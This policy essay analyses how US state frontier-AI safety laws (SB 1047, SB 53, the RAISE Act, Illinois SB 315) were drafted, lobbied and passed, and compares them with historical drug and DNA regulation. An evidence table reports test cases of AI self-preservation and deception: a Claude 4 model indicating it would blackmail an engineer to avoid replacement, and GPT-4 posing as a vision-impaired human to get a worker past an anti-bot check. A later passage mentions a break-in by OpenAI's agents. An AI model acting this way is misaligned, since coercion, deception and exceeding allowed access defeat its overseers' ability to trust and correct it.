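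The outside check is what Illinois has restored, and it can make up for some of the lost money. A company deciding whether to skip a test has to consider the chance of getting caught as well as the size of the fine. Suppose the state had a 5% chance of discovering the broken promise without an audit:

June 2025 RAISE Act: 0.05 × $10 million = $500,000
SB 315: chance of discovery × $1 million

To match the New York figure, an audit would have to raise the chance of discovery to 50%. That seems achievable for an easily checked promise, such as outside testing before release, but much less so for a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards. The 5% is invented. A higher starting figure would make the comparison worse for Illinois, and above 10% even a perfect audit couldn't make up the difference. The calculation also leaves out bad publicity, which may worry a large AI company more than $1 million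 does.

The Illinois audit could also help the attorneys general of California and New York, who have no auditors of their own. If a company uses the same framework in every state, the two offices could cite a published report that it broke the framework as evidence.

New York and Illinois restored SB 1047's 72-hour reporting deadline after California had set one of 15 days, but they also adopted California's narrow list of reportable incidents. If the incident in this example had been a theft of the model's weights that injured nobody, the company would have missed the deadline under SB 1047 and the June RAISE Act, but would have had nothing to report under the three laws now enacted.

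No state has restored the ban on dangerous releases. In this example, none of the three acts would require the company to stop selling its untested model, even while three attorneys general were suing it.

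## Who wrote and pushed these bills, and which events did they cite?

Advocacy groups worried about catastrophic AI risk sponsored both California bills and helped shape the Illinois one. They relied mostly on forecasts, laboratory tests and warnings from experts. But a 2024 dispute over OpenAI's employee contracts led California legislators to strengthen their whistleblower rules. When Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the bill's House sponsor could point to attacks that had already happened.

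In California, a bill's "author" is the legislator who introduces it, and a "sponsor" is an outside group that proposes or promotes it. In New York and Illinois, the sponsor is the legislator who introduces the bill.

### SB 1047 and the open letters of 2023

Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, with Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern as coauthors, according to his office. Its three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Encode Justice, now called Encode, which recruits young people to campaign on AI; and Economic Security California Action. The last group was at least as interested in the power of big technology companies as in catastrophes, and it especially wanted CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the bill would have set up. Committee analyses list a bill's sponsors but not the sponsors' donors, so they don't show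 who paid for the campaign.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety had also released a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had called in an open letter for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

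The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an April staff analysis, quoted both texts. Legislative staff thus cited the Center's warning as a reason for a bill that the Center's own lobbying arm sponsored.

The same analysis shows that no catastrophe prompted the bill. Wiener said safety tests showed that current models "do not yet possess hazardous capabilities" but gave warning signs that much larger ones might. Staff quoted a think-tank report arguing that waiting for concrete harms would almost certainly mean regulating too late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), from June, describes the bill as dealing with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist" and calls it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm.

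Opponents also described the bill as aimed at harms that had not yet happened, but they meant this as a criticism. Eight of California's 52 US House members wrote that it concentrated on large-scale disasters while "largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks" such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. The computer scientist Andrew Ng told KQED that start-ups would have to hire lawyers and auditors to guard against "purely hypothetical risks". SB 1047 can confidently be classed as anticipatory because the two sides agreed on this and on little else.

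Advocacy alone may not have been enough to produce the bill. Some of the concern is much older than ChatGPT. In January 2017 AI researchers, economists and philosophers met at Asilomar, California, and drew up 23 principles, one of which treats AI's risks as potentially "catastrophic or existential". California's legislature endorsed the principles in a resolution the following year, but SB 1047 came more than five years after that. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the 2023 letters followed within months. These releases weren't harms, but they probably explain the bill's timing better than the advocacy does. "Advocacy, not incident" is accurate for SB 1047 as long as it doesn't rule out visible progress in the technology as a further cause.

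### The dispute over OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI faced a backlash in May 2024 after Vox reported that former employees could lose stock options worth up to millions of dollars if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. The next month, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google published an open letter asking for better protection for whistleblowers. Assembly staff quoted the letter at length at the top of their June analysis of SB 1047.

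Legislators expanded the bill's whistleblower protections on that committee's recommendation, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said she had helped add protections because punitive agreements made people in the industry feel muzzled.

This dispute is the best evidence against the claim that no event prompted the frontier laws, but it explains only why the bill's whistleblower rules became broader, not why the bill had such rules or any of its other duties. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in April, before the Vox report, already barred developers from punishing employees who told the Attorney General that the company was breaking the act. The letter's signers objected that protections of this kind "focus on illegal activity", when many of the risks they worried about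 weren't yet regulated. The final bill dropped that limit, as they had asked.

The dispute included one allegation about the release of a model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said that in 2022 Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without the required approval. He was describing a breach of procedure rather than an injury. He told The Markup that SB 1047 would have prevented the breach or led an employee to report it promptly. The bill seems unlikely to have prevented it, since its main duties wouldn't have applied. Even in 2024, the most advanced models had used only about a tenth of the computation in the bill's threshold. The whistleblower rules might have helped an employee, but only one who had reason to think that the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

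In September 2024 about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement supporting the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their belief that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", which is a forecast, but one made by people with direct experience of the technology.

### SB 53's two origins

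SB 53 originally had much more to do with the OpenAI dispute than its final text does. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2025 analysis describes a bill with only two parts, whistleblower protection and CalCompute. Its sponsors, Encode, Economic Security California Action and Secure AI Project, argued that AI engineers would probably be the first to know about a serious danger but that their contracts might stop them from reporting it. The committee received no timely opposition.

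The claim that no event was involved is fairly weak for that short bill. Wiener introduced it after a specific and well-known dispute, and its duties matched what the employees had complained about, although he had carried over the idea from SB 1047, where an early form of it came before the dispute. The claim is stronger for the safety frameworks and incident reports, which he added in July 2025, after the governor's working group had finished its report. His office said that the expanded bill "codifies" voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. These duties therefore came from an expert report and the companies' existing commitments.

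At a hearing on 11 September 2025, recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked Wiener what the worst scenario was. He mentioned weapons of mass destruction and attacks on the banking system or the electric grid, and said these concerns had "come out from the labs". He also mentioned chatbots that had tried to get children to kill themselves, but said this was "maybe a little bit different than this bill".

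Wiener was right about that, since a single suicide is far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. He played down the connection even though a politician asking for votes has good reason to connect his bill to a tragedy voters have heard of. That makes his comment better evidence than any of the prepared statements.

The witnesses also differed from those for the chatbot law, SB 243, who included Sewell Setzer's mother. Adam Billen of Encode and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action testified for SB 53, with Olle focusing on CalCompute. Representatives of Anthropic, Secure AI Project and the philanthropic group Omidyar Network also voiced support. Billen mentioned a letter in which Attorney General Rob Bonta had criticized a large AI developer over safety, but most of his testimony was about holding companies to their promises. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1.

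In its written analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection distinguished risks that had "already had real-world impacts" from less established ones. The distinction helps in sorting the events it cited:

| Kind of evidence | Examples in the committee's analysis | Does SB 53 address it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts and expert statements | The 2023 statement on extinction; the International AI Safety Report | Yes |
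| Experiments and tests | MIT students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour; GPT-4 claimed to be a vision-impaired human so that a worker would solve a puzzle meant to block bots; a Claude 4 model indicated that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement | Yes, where it bears on catastrophic risk |
| Harms or deceptions that had occurred | Deepfakes intended to influence elections; chatbots that secretly posed as people on Reddit | No |

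The experiments provide useful but limited evidence. The students didn't make a pathogen. The governor's working group had advised legislators to ask about "marginal risk", meaning how much a model adds to what someone could already do with older tools such as a search engine. The exercise shows what chatbots would explain to a novice, but not how much the novice could have learned without them. The committee acknowledged that it had seen the deceptive behaviour only in research settings and that experts disagreed about how much it mattered.

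Harms to children may still have helped SB 53 find supporters. By June 2024, 39 organizations had registered support for SB 1047, many of them AI safety groups and small technology companies. More than 50 registered support for SB 53, including Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and other groups concerned with children. The bill's frameworks and incident reports don't deal specifically with children, so the children's groups may have seen it as a first step or wanted some law on AI companies.

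The claim that advocacy rather than an incident prompted the legislation is about as well supported for SB 53's duties on catastrophic risk as for SB 1047, if advocacy includes the working group's advice. For the whistleblower rules, the claim is wrong unless "incident" means only harm done by an AI system.

### New York's borrowed text

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored the RAISE Act. Legislators introduced it in March 2025, a little over five months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The best evidence of its origin is its text, because the June 2025 version took so much from SB 1047. The provisions it borrowed already existed in 2024, so they can't have been a response to any event in 2025.

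The clause on distilled models was new. If CSIS is right, it was a response to another product release, DeepSeek's R1. The same argument applies to the March 2026 replacement, because it followed SB 53.

The text of the RAISE Act can't show why legislators voted for it, and an event might have helped it pass even though none inspired its drafting. No such event is known, so the act counts as anticipatory. This conclusion is less certain than it is for the California bills, whose author and committees discussed the question openly.

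There is some evidence that industry helped weaken the act. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the loss of its audit requirement to months of negotiation with "heavy industry influence". The paper says New York passed the requirement and then dropped it, whereas legislators cut it a few days before they passed the bill. Industry influence could still explain the cut, but the negotiations that mattered would have taken place before the June vote.

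### Illinois, where legislators could cite attacks

Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech sponsored SB 315. Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project, which had co-sponsored SB 53, was among the advocates who helped shape it.

At the signing on 6 July 2026, Didech argued that the harms were not theoretical. Dougherty quotes him as saying that "we have already seen the first AI-inspired mass shooting" and that someone had used AI systems to attack a municipal water and drainage utility. No sponsor of the earlier bills had made such direct claims about past harm. Didech also alluded to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had said was too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public.

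These events fit SB 315 to different degrees:

- **The mass shooting** fits badly. The act's rule on weapons doesn't extend to guns. If a chatbot encouraged someone who then shot 60 people, the deaths would probably fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk, because a person committed the crime.
- **The attack on the utility** fits better, since the act covers cyberattacks. But it would count only if the model had acted unsupervised and the harm had been catastrophic, and Didech described people using AI as a tool.
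- **Mythos** fits best, because a safety framework is supposed to deal with exactly this kind of decision about a release. But the news was that a company had withheld a model, so it is evidence of a dangerous ability and not of a harm.

The timing also suggests that these events weren't the source of SB 315's text. Didech's first audit bill dates from February 2025, before Mythos existed, and most of the rest of SB 315 came from California and New York. The attacks may still have helped the bill pass. They would have given wavering legislators a reason to vote yes, and SB 315 passed by larger margins in Illinois than SB 1047 had in California.

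Those margins have other good explanations, though. Two large states had already enacted nearly the same law, and two of the biggest developers supported the Illinois bill. At the signing, Edly-Allen and Governor Pritzker both complained that Congress had not acted. Didech's remarks came more than five weeks after the final vote, so they are weak evidence of what had persuaded his colleagues. There is good evidence that advocacy, rather than an incident, explains how the Illinois bill was drafted, but this is only a plausible explanation for why it passed.

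### Who opposed the bills

SB 1047 drew much more opposition than its sponsors had expected. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told Fortune (2024) that he had not foreseen such a massive counter-offensive against what he considered "super-reasonable" proposals. The registered opponents in June 2024 included the California Chamber of Commerce, the technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress, the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association. The members of the last two groups presumably had no plans to train a frontier model. Such a long list reflects the Chamber of Commerce's ability to gather allies more than the number of businesses the bill would have affected.

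Some of the objections were sound. An early version of the bill let developers get an exemption by showing that a model lacked hazardous capabilities, but they had to show this before training it. The Chamber of Commerce called this a "catch-22", because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The Assembly committee agreed that the rule was confusing and removed the exemption.

Other warnings were exaggerated. The start-up investor Y Combinator circulated a letter signed by more than 130 founders, warning that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener disputed this. According to The Markup, the fear came from a rule that would have made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's design or testing. An honest developer who failed to foresee a crime would not have committed perjury.

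Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and a founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open-source models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, and DeepSeek released R1 less than four months later. Chinese progress clearly didn't depend on the bill passing, though this doesn't prove the bill would have been harmless to American developers.

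Opponents of SB 53 raised conflicting objections. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that the bill should regulate models by their risk rather than by their developer's size, since a small company can build a dangerous model. But Nolan (2025) reports in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* that Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the law "risks squeezing out startups". Extending the stricter duties to small developers would address the trade groups' objection but worsen the problem McCune described. Thomas Woodside of Secure AI Project called the worry about start-ups "overblown", given what it costs to train a covered model.

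In Illinois the dispute was mostly about audits. TechNet's Ninia Linero told a committee in May 2026 that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. NetChoice, another trade group, also opposed the bill. NYU Stern considers the audit argument weak because auditors have until 2028 to prepare and need only check whether a company followed its own framework. The point about the audits' limited scope is more convincing than the one about preparation time, though NYU Stern concedes that no auditor could meaningfully check a promise such as "may also solicit external expert input".

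The public probably favoured AI regulation in general. Tran cites polling in which most Americans supported stronger rules for AI, and one survey in which more people worried that the government would do too little than too much. She doesn't give the samples or the exact questions. People angry about deepfakes or afraid of losing their jobs could have given the same answers, so these polls don't show that the public wanted laws about catastrophic risk in particular.

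### How the companies' positions moved

Wiener had to deny an accusation that technology giants had drafted SB 1047 to protect themselves, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. The accusation is hard to believe because so many of them fought the bill. Google claimed the bill would help make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and Meta said it would deter innovation. The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM back, also opposed it.

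**Anthropic** moved first, offering to support SB 1047 if legislators made certain changes, including abolishing the proposed Frontier Model Division. After Wiener adopted several of them, the company said the bill's "benefits likely outweigh the costs", Fortune (2024) reported. It supported SB 53 more firmly, arguing in a letter to the Assembly that without such a law, competition could give developers growing reasons to "dial back" their safety programs. It also noted that the bill would formalize what it was already doing. Both reasons may be sincere, but a company also benefits when a law makes its rivals spend money on measures it already funds.

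**Google and Meta** became quieter but did not support SB 53. Tran reports that both lobbied against it, though neither spoke at the September 2025 hearing, where trade groups raised most of the objections. When Dixon asked why the large platforms hadn't taken a position, Wiener replied that he couldn't speak for them. After Newsom signed the law, Meta called it "a positive step" towards balanced regulation.

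**OpenAI** changed its position the most. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. After SB 53 became law, it said it was pleased that California had created a path towards "harmonization with the federal government". In April 2026, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee that the company still thought the federal government was best placed to lead, but that California, New York and Illinois could set a common direction for the country. OpenAI then supported SB 315, including the audits.

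Differences between the bills explain part of this change, since SB 1047 could have blocked a release and SB 315 can't. By 2026 California's law already bound OpenAI and New York's soon would, so a third law with nearly the same text added few costs apart from the audit. Passing SB 315 also made Illinois less likely to adopt something different. OpenAI's support for SB 315 is therefore poor evidence that it would have accepted SB 1047.

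Encode told CalMatters, in *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, that Governor Newsom's office also helped shape the last amendments to SB 53. Advocates got these bills introduced but had much less control over which duties stayed in them.

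## Why did no harm produce a frontier law before mid-2026?

AI harms led to several laws between 2024 and mid-2026, but none of those laws set rules for how companies train or test their largest models. The harms probably led to other kinds of law because people could trace a harm to a product much more easily than to a decision made in training. Legislators passed frontier laws without a harm prompting them, probably because advocates had a text ready and the companies had already promised much of what ended up in it.

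Five explanations are worth testing. They are compatible, so the issue is how much each one explains.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| **No qualifying event.** The harms of 2023–2025 were not catastrophic | A big enough harm, or an alarming near miss, would produce a frontier law |
| **Attribution.** People could trace a harm to a product but not to a training decision | Laws passed after harms regulate whoever supplied or used the product |
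| **Low cost of consent.** A few rich companies had already promised safety frameworks | Duties that match the promises pass, and costlier ones fail |
| **Organised advocates.** They had a text and a willing legislator | Bills appear regardless of the news and reuse earlier wording |
| **Fear of a federal override.** Similar state laws looked safer | States copy one another once Washington threatens to displace their laws |

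### Kingdon's window and Birkland's focusing events

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments take up some ideas and ignore others. He described three largely independent "streams": problems (the conditions competing for officials' attention), policy (the proposals specialists are working on) and politics (who holds office, what interest groups want and the national mood). A proposal has its best chance when the three meet, during a "window" that usually closes soon.

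Because windows are short, a solution often has to exist before anyone in power is looking for it. In extracts on the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* page, Kingdon compares the specialists' world to a "primeval soup" in which ideas float for years in papers, hearings and draft bills, and combine with one another. He calls the slow work of getting people used to an idea "softening up". SB 1047 fits this description well, since its parts reappeared in other bills in new combinations after the veto.

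Kingdon writes that problems get officials' attention through indicators (statistics and other measures), feedback on existing programs, and focusing events. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes his view that problems often "need a little push", which might come from a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. Most of the evidence behind the frontier laws consisted of indicators, such as the test in which OpenAI's o3 outscored virologists.

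Thomas Birkland, who co-wrote the paper, had defined a focusing event more precisely in 1997 as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time. The fake Biden calls meet every part of this definition. The release of ChatGPT meets only some of it, because the public and policymakers heard about it together but the dangers it suggested weren't concentrated on a particular place or group.

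Birkland calls these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much effect one will have. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings get enormous attention but seldom change the law. DeLeo and colleagues add that a single event rarely creates an opportunity for policy change. More often, the opportunity comes as experience of a problem accumulates, sometimes in neighbouring jurisdictions.

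A window can also open without a disaster. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) lists elections, interest-group advocacy and changes in public mood among the political developments that can open one. That makes Kingdon's model hard to refute, because any law that passes can be taken as proof that a window was open. The model is more useful for working out which stream changed, and two older cases show how different the answers can be.

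### A drug law that needed a disaster

In 1962, the thalidomide scandal led Congress to require drug companies to prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it, an idea that predated the scandal.

When Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee's antitrust subcommittee moved from investigating the steel industry to prescription drugs, he mainly wanted to make drugs cheaper through competition, partly by changing patent law. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare was considering its own drug bill. Its drafter, Theodore Ellenbogen, insisted in the National Library of Medicine interview *Theodore Ellenbogen* (1974) that the department had thought of the effectiveness rule before Kefauver took it up. His interviewer, the historian Richard McFadyen, suspected that Kefauver's hearings had prompted the department to act. Ellenbogen had an interest in claiming the credit, but on either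 account officials were discussing these ideas with Kefauver's subcommittee before President Eisenhower left office in January 1961.

Kefauver's bill lacked enough support in the Senate, and he later said it was losing momentum. To revive it, he told the press in July 1962 about thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that in the United States, the company Richardson-Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors while it waited for approval to sell the drug. The doctors gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 were pregnant, and 17 of those later reported babies with deformities.

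Both houses passed a revised bill unanimously that October. McFadyen thought that without thalidomide there would probably have been no law at all.

The thalidomide disaster therefore drove the law's passage, but not the drafting of its best-known rule. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, so a company could have proved it effective and still harmed the babies. The new controls on clinical trials addressed the disaster much more directly. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on neglected drugs, explains that companies could previously send experimental drugs to qualified investigators as long as they labelled them as experimental. The 1962 law put the Food and Drug Administration in charge of overseeing drug development. Congress also removed most of Kefauver's provisions on price competition, which had nothing to do with thalidomide.

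Something similar happened with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. Ellenbogen recalled that it took three Congresses to pass, and that its section on new drugs got in "almost accidentally" after Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine made with a poisonous solvent, killed about 100 people. Congress added a duty after the disaster to a bill that was already years old.

The thalidomide scandal was close enough to the subject of Senator Kefauver's drug bill to rescue part of it. Senator Wiener passed up a similar chance when he told legislators that suicides linked to chatbots were a little different from SB 53. His bill was about mass casualties and had little to do with a teenager's suicide.

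### Limits on DNA research before any accident

The rules on recombinant DNA show that strict limits don't always follow a disaster. By the early 1970s, scientists could cut viral and bacterial DNA at chosen sites and splice the pieces into combinations not found in nature, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Nobody knew whether an altered microbe might escape and spread disease.

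In 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, California, where AI researchers would hold a meeting on principles in 2017. The 1975 scientists worked out rules for risky experiments before doing them, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned many of those rules into official guidelines in June 1976, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). The guidelines prohibited a few kinds of experiment and required special containment for others, long before there was any product to sell.

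On the day the guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a total ban, which would have covered Harvard and MIT. The universities agreed to pause experiments that needed a high level of containment while an eight-member citizens' board studied the question. In February 1977 the council let the work resume under rules that Time's *DOOMSDAY* called only slightly stricter than the federal ones. Scientists were relieved, because they had feared a patchwork of local restrictions. Congress never passed a federal law, which some supporters had wanted in order to stop cities from setting tougher standards, much like today's argument over state AI laws.

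The feared accidents didn't happen, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that many people by then thought early estimates had exaggerated the risk.

This case differs from frontier AI in two ways. The scientists who would have to obey the rules had asked for them, and the NIH could enforce them through research grants without persuading a legislature. Private laboratories, which didn't depend on those grants, remained largely outside the rules. A state has no comparable leverage over AI companies, so it needs a statute to restrict them, and they can lobby against it.

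### Were the harms too small?

None of the AI harms of 2023–2025 came close to 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. Lawmakers had no catastrophe to respond to, but this is almost true by definition, since the drafters set the thresholds for a catastrophe far above anything that had happened. The lack of a catastrophe doesn't explain why smaller harms led to no rules on development. California could have required developers to test how a model responds to suicidal teenagers without waiting for a catastrophe.

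Thalidomide is evidence against the idea that only an enormous harm will do. Seventeen American cases would fall well short of SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, and a court might treat each one as a separate incident anyway. They still helped to produce a law that keeps untested drugs off the market. (The comparison flatters the American figures somewhat, because thalidomide had injured thousands of babies abroad and Congress knew it.)

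An alarming near miss should also count under Birkland's definition, because an event can qualify by revealing a possible future harm. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 is a good test. The model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS recounts that the White House briefly considered having the government review the most capable models before release, and that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, talked about releasing models only "after they've been proven safe". But the order issued in June set up a voluntary scheme.

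That month the government also issued an export control directive blocking people who weren't US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. The directive strictly limited who could use the models but did not regulate how Anthropic trained them. Mythos therefore had some of the effect expected of a focusing event, but Congress passed no frontier law. Mythos may have helped SB 315 pass the Illinois legislature in May, though most of the bill's text predated it.

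The lack of a catastrophe probably weakened the case for strict duties, but it can't explain why the harms that did occur led to laws on deployment.

### Could anyone trace a harm to training?

The laws passed after AI harms regulate people and companies that a victim could name, such as the caller using a fake voice, the website showing a fake picture, or the company running a chatbot. It is much harder to trace a harm back to the developer of the underlying model.

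Suppose a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager four hundred messages into a conversation. The cause might be something in the text the model learned from, the examples used to tune it, the operator's instructions for the character, the lack of a filter, or some mixture of these. A parent with a transcript can see what the chatbot wrote but not why, and the developer may not know either. By contrast, thalidomide caused a distinctive injury, and its manufacturer had made a specific decision to hand out the pill before anyone had approved it.

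How people describe a problem also narrows the solutions they consider, as DeLeo and colleagues point out. The girls whose classmates made fake nudes of them complained that platforms wouldn't take the pictures down, and Congress wrote a rule requiring platforms to remove them. The bill might have been quite different if the public debate had been mostly about why image models could make fake nudes of real people at all.

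The history of SB 243 is some evidence against the attribution explanation. An earlier version would have restricted manipulative design, so legislators could see a connection between the harm and how the company had built its product. They later removed that restriction, and difficulty in tracing the cause doesn't explain the removal well.

Another, simpler explanation is that rules on deployment work faster. A website can remove a picture in 48 hours, while a new rule on training helps only when the next model comes out. Both explanations predict the same laws, so the laws don't show which is right. A harm during development, with no product or customer involved, would be a better test. The first prominent one was the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

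Attribution is still the best available explanation for what the harm-driven laws regulate. It fits all three main cases, as well as Minnesota's nudification law, which covers the tool but not the model underlying it.

### Had the companies already agreed?

Leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and 20 had joined by CSIS's count. They promised to assess and reduce severe risks, protect their models and publish safety frameworks. The companies probably helped negotiate the text in the weeks before the summit, and it is less demanding than most of the bills.

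Most of the duties that passed resemble these promises, as expected if the frontier laws passed because companies could easily agree to them. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while those that mirrored industry practice became law. SB 1047's full-shutdown requirement, one of its most disputed parts, appears in none of the later bills CSIS compared from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan.

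But the signers of the Seoul commitments also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. This is much like SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases, which several signers fought. Under the Seoul commitments, though, each company sets its own thresholds, whereas under SB 1047 a court could have decided that a risk was unreasonable. The companies may have resisted the duty itself less than having someone else judge whether they had met it.

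The history of outside evaluation supports this reading. California and New York each included an outside check in a draft and later removed it. In Europe, the industry objected when the AI Act's code of practice called for outside evaluators. The final version lets a company go without one if its model is similar enough to a model already considered safe, or if it can't find a qualified expert. Illinois kept its audit, but the auditor doesn't decide how much risk is acceptable.

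The explanation that SB 53 put little burden on companies has weaknesses too. Google and Meta had signed in Seoul and still lobbied against the bill, so writing a promise into law must have burdened them in some way. SB 53 also includes incident reports, whistleblower protections and penalties, none of which simply repeats the Seoul text. And some companies hadn't been keeping their promises. CSIS cites a Midas Project tracker that gave Anthropic a B– for its record on the Seoul commitments and the other leading companies a C or worse. It also cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. For a company with a poor record, a legal duty to follow its framework could be a real burden.

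It's also unclear whether the companies' consent or the pressure on them came first. In 2023, when governments were most worried about AI safety, OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models, which is stricter than anything a state has enacted. Companies may have made promises partly to head off tougher laws. Anthropic went further and published a proposed transparency framework, which it explicitly offered to legislators while they were debating the main state bills. CSIS calls the process "coevolution". Low cost explains which duties survived in the final laws better than the other explanations do, but it can't explain why anyone proposed a law.

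### A ready text and a threat from Washington

Advocacy does explain why there were bills. Advocates had sponsored SB 1047 before the Seoul summit, and its wording reappeared in a New York bill within months of the veto. Kingdon's model predicts this kind of persistence, in which specialists recombine parts of a failed proposal until some version passes.

But advocates, a text and a willing legislator aren't enough to pass a bill, since SB 1047 had all three and failed. Michigan's H.B. 4668 and Massachusetts's S. 2630 have much in common with the enacted laws, but both were still at an early stage when CSIS compared them in mid-2026. Organised advocacy isn't unique to frontier laws either, since Encode also supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act. It was still probably necessary for the frontier laws, which had no victims to speak for them at hearings.

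Fear of a federal override can't explain the first bills either. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, when President Biden's executive order treated frontier AI as a safety problem. The threat became serious in 2025, when Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act during that debate. If the threat had been pushing states towards a common text, New York should have chosen a moderate bill, but it passed one closer to SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed.

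The timing fits better at the end of 2025. In December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on condition that the legislature amend it. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, call the result a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect", in which other places adopt California's rules. Legislators introduced the amendment in January 2026.

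Matching state laws are easier to defend against the complaint that companies face a patchwork of rules. But they are also cheaper for companies to follow and quicker to write, so New York could have copied California without considering a federal override. Evidence that Hochul or the legislators chose California's text to survive an override would settle the question, but the dates alone don't. The override explanation may account for little more than how similar the laws became.

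### Why three laws prove less than they seem to

Three enacted laws are very few for testing five explanations, and they aren't independent, because New York and Illinois copied much of their text from California. Illinois's law also includes safety frameworks, but given the copying, this is weak evidence that legislators arrive at frameworks on their own when no harm has occurred.

Some of the same people and groups were also involved in both the state bills and the European code, so Europe isn't an independent confirmation either, even though it has a different legal system. According to CSIS, state lawmakers coordinated their bills, and many of the same civil society groups worked on the state bills and the code, in some cases with money from the same philanthropic sources. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the code. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the report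 that Newsom commissioned and was vice chair of another of the code's working groups.

All three states also had Democratic governors and legislatures. Democrats may be more willing to regulate technology companies, or they may have wanted to oppose a Republican president who disliked such laws. Massachusetts had a Democratic governor and legislature too, but its bill hadn't passed, so Democratic control can't be sufficient. We won't know whether it is necessary until a state under Republican control enacts a similar law or clearly rejects one.

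There are too few cases for a useful statistical comparison, but we can check the order of events in each one, including when somebody wrote a duty, who objected, and when it disappeared. This evidence can rule out some explanations, such as the idea that the attacks Representative Didech cited inspired the Illinois audit. It can't show what California would have done if an AI system had killed 60 people in 2024.

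### Do laws without an incident end up weaker?

A wider set of cases shows a less consistent pattern than the frontier laws, which on their own would suggest that advocacy without an incident produces only disclosure rules.

| Rule | Did an incident drive its passage? | Could it stop a release, a sale or research? | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law of 1962 | Yes | Yes | Became the basis of modern drug approval |
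| NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, 1976 | No | Yes | Relaxed in stages |
| SB 1047 | No | Yes | Passed by the legislature, then vetoed |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | No | Yes | Signed on condition of a milder replacement |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | No | No | Enacted |
| SB 243 | Yes | No | Enacted without its duty on manipulative design |

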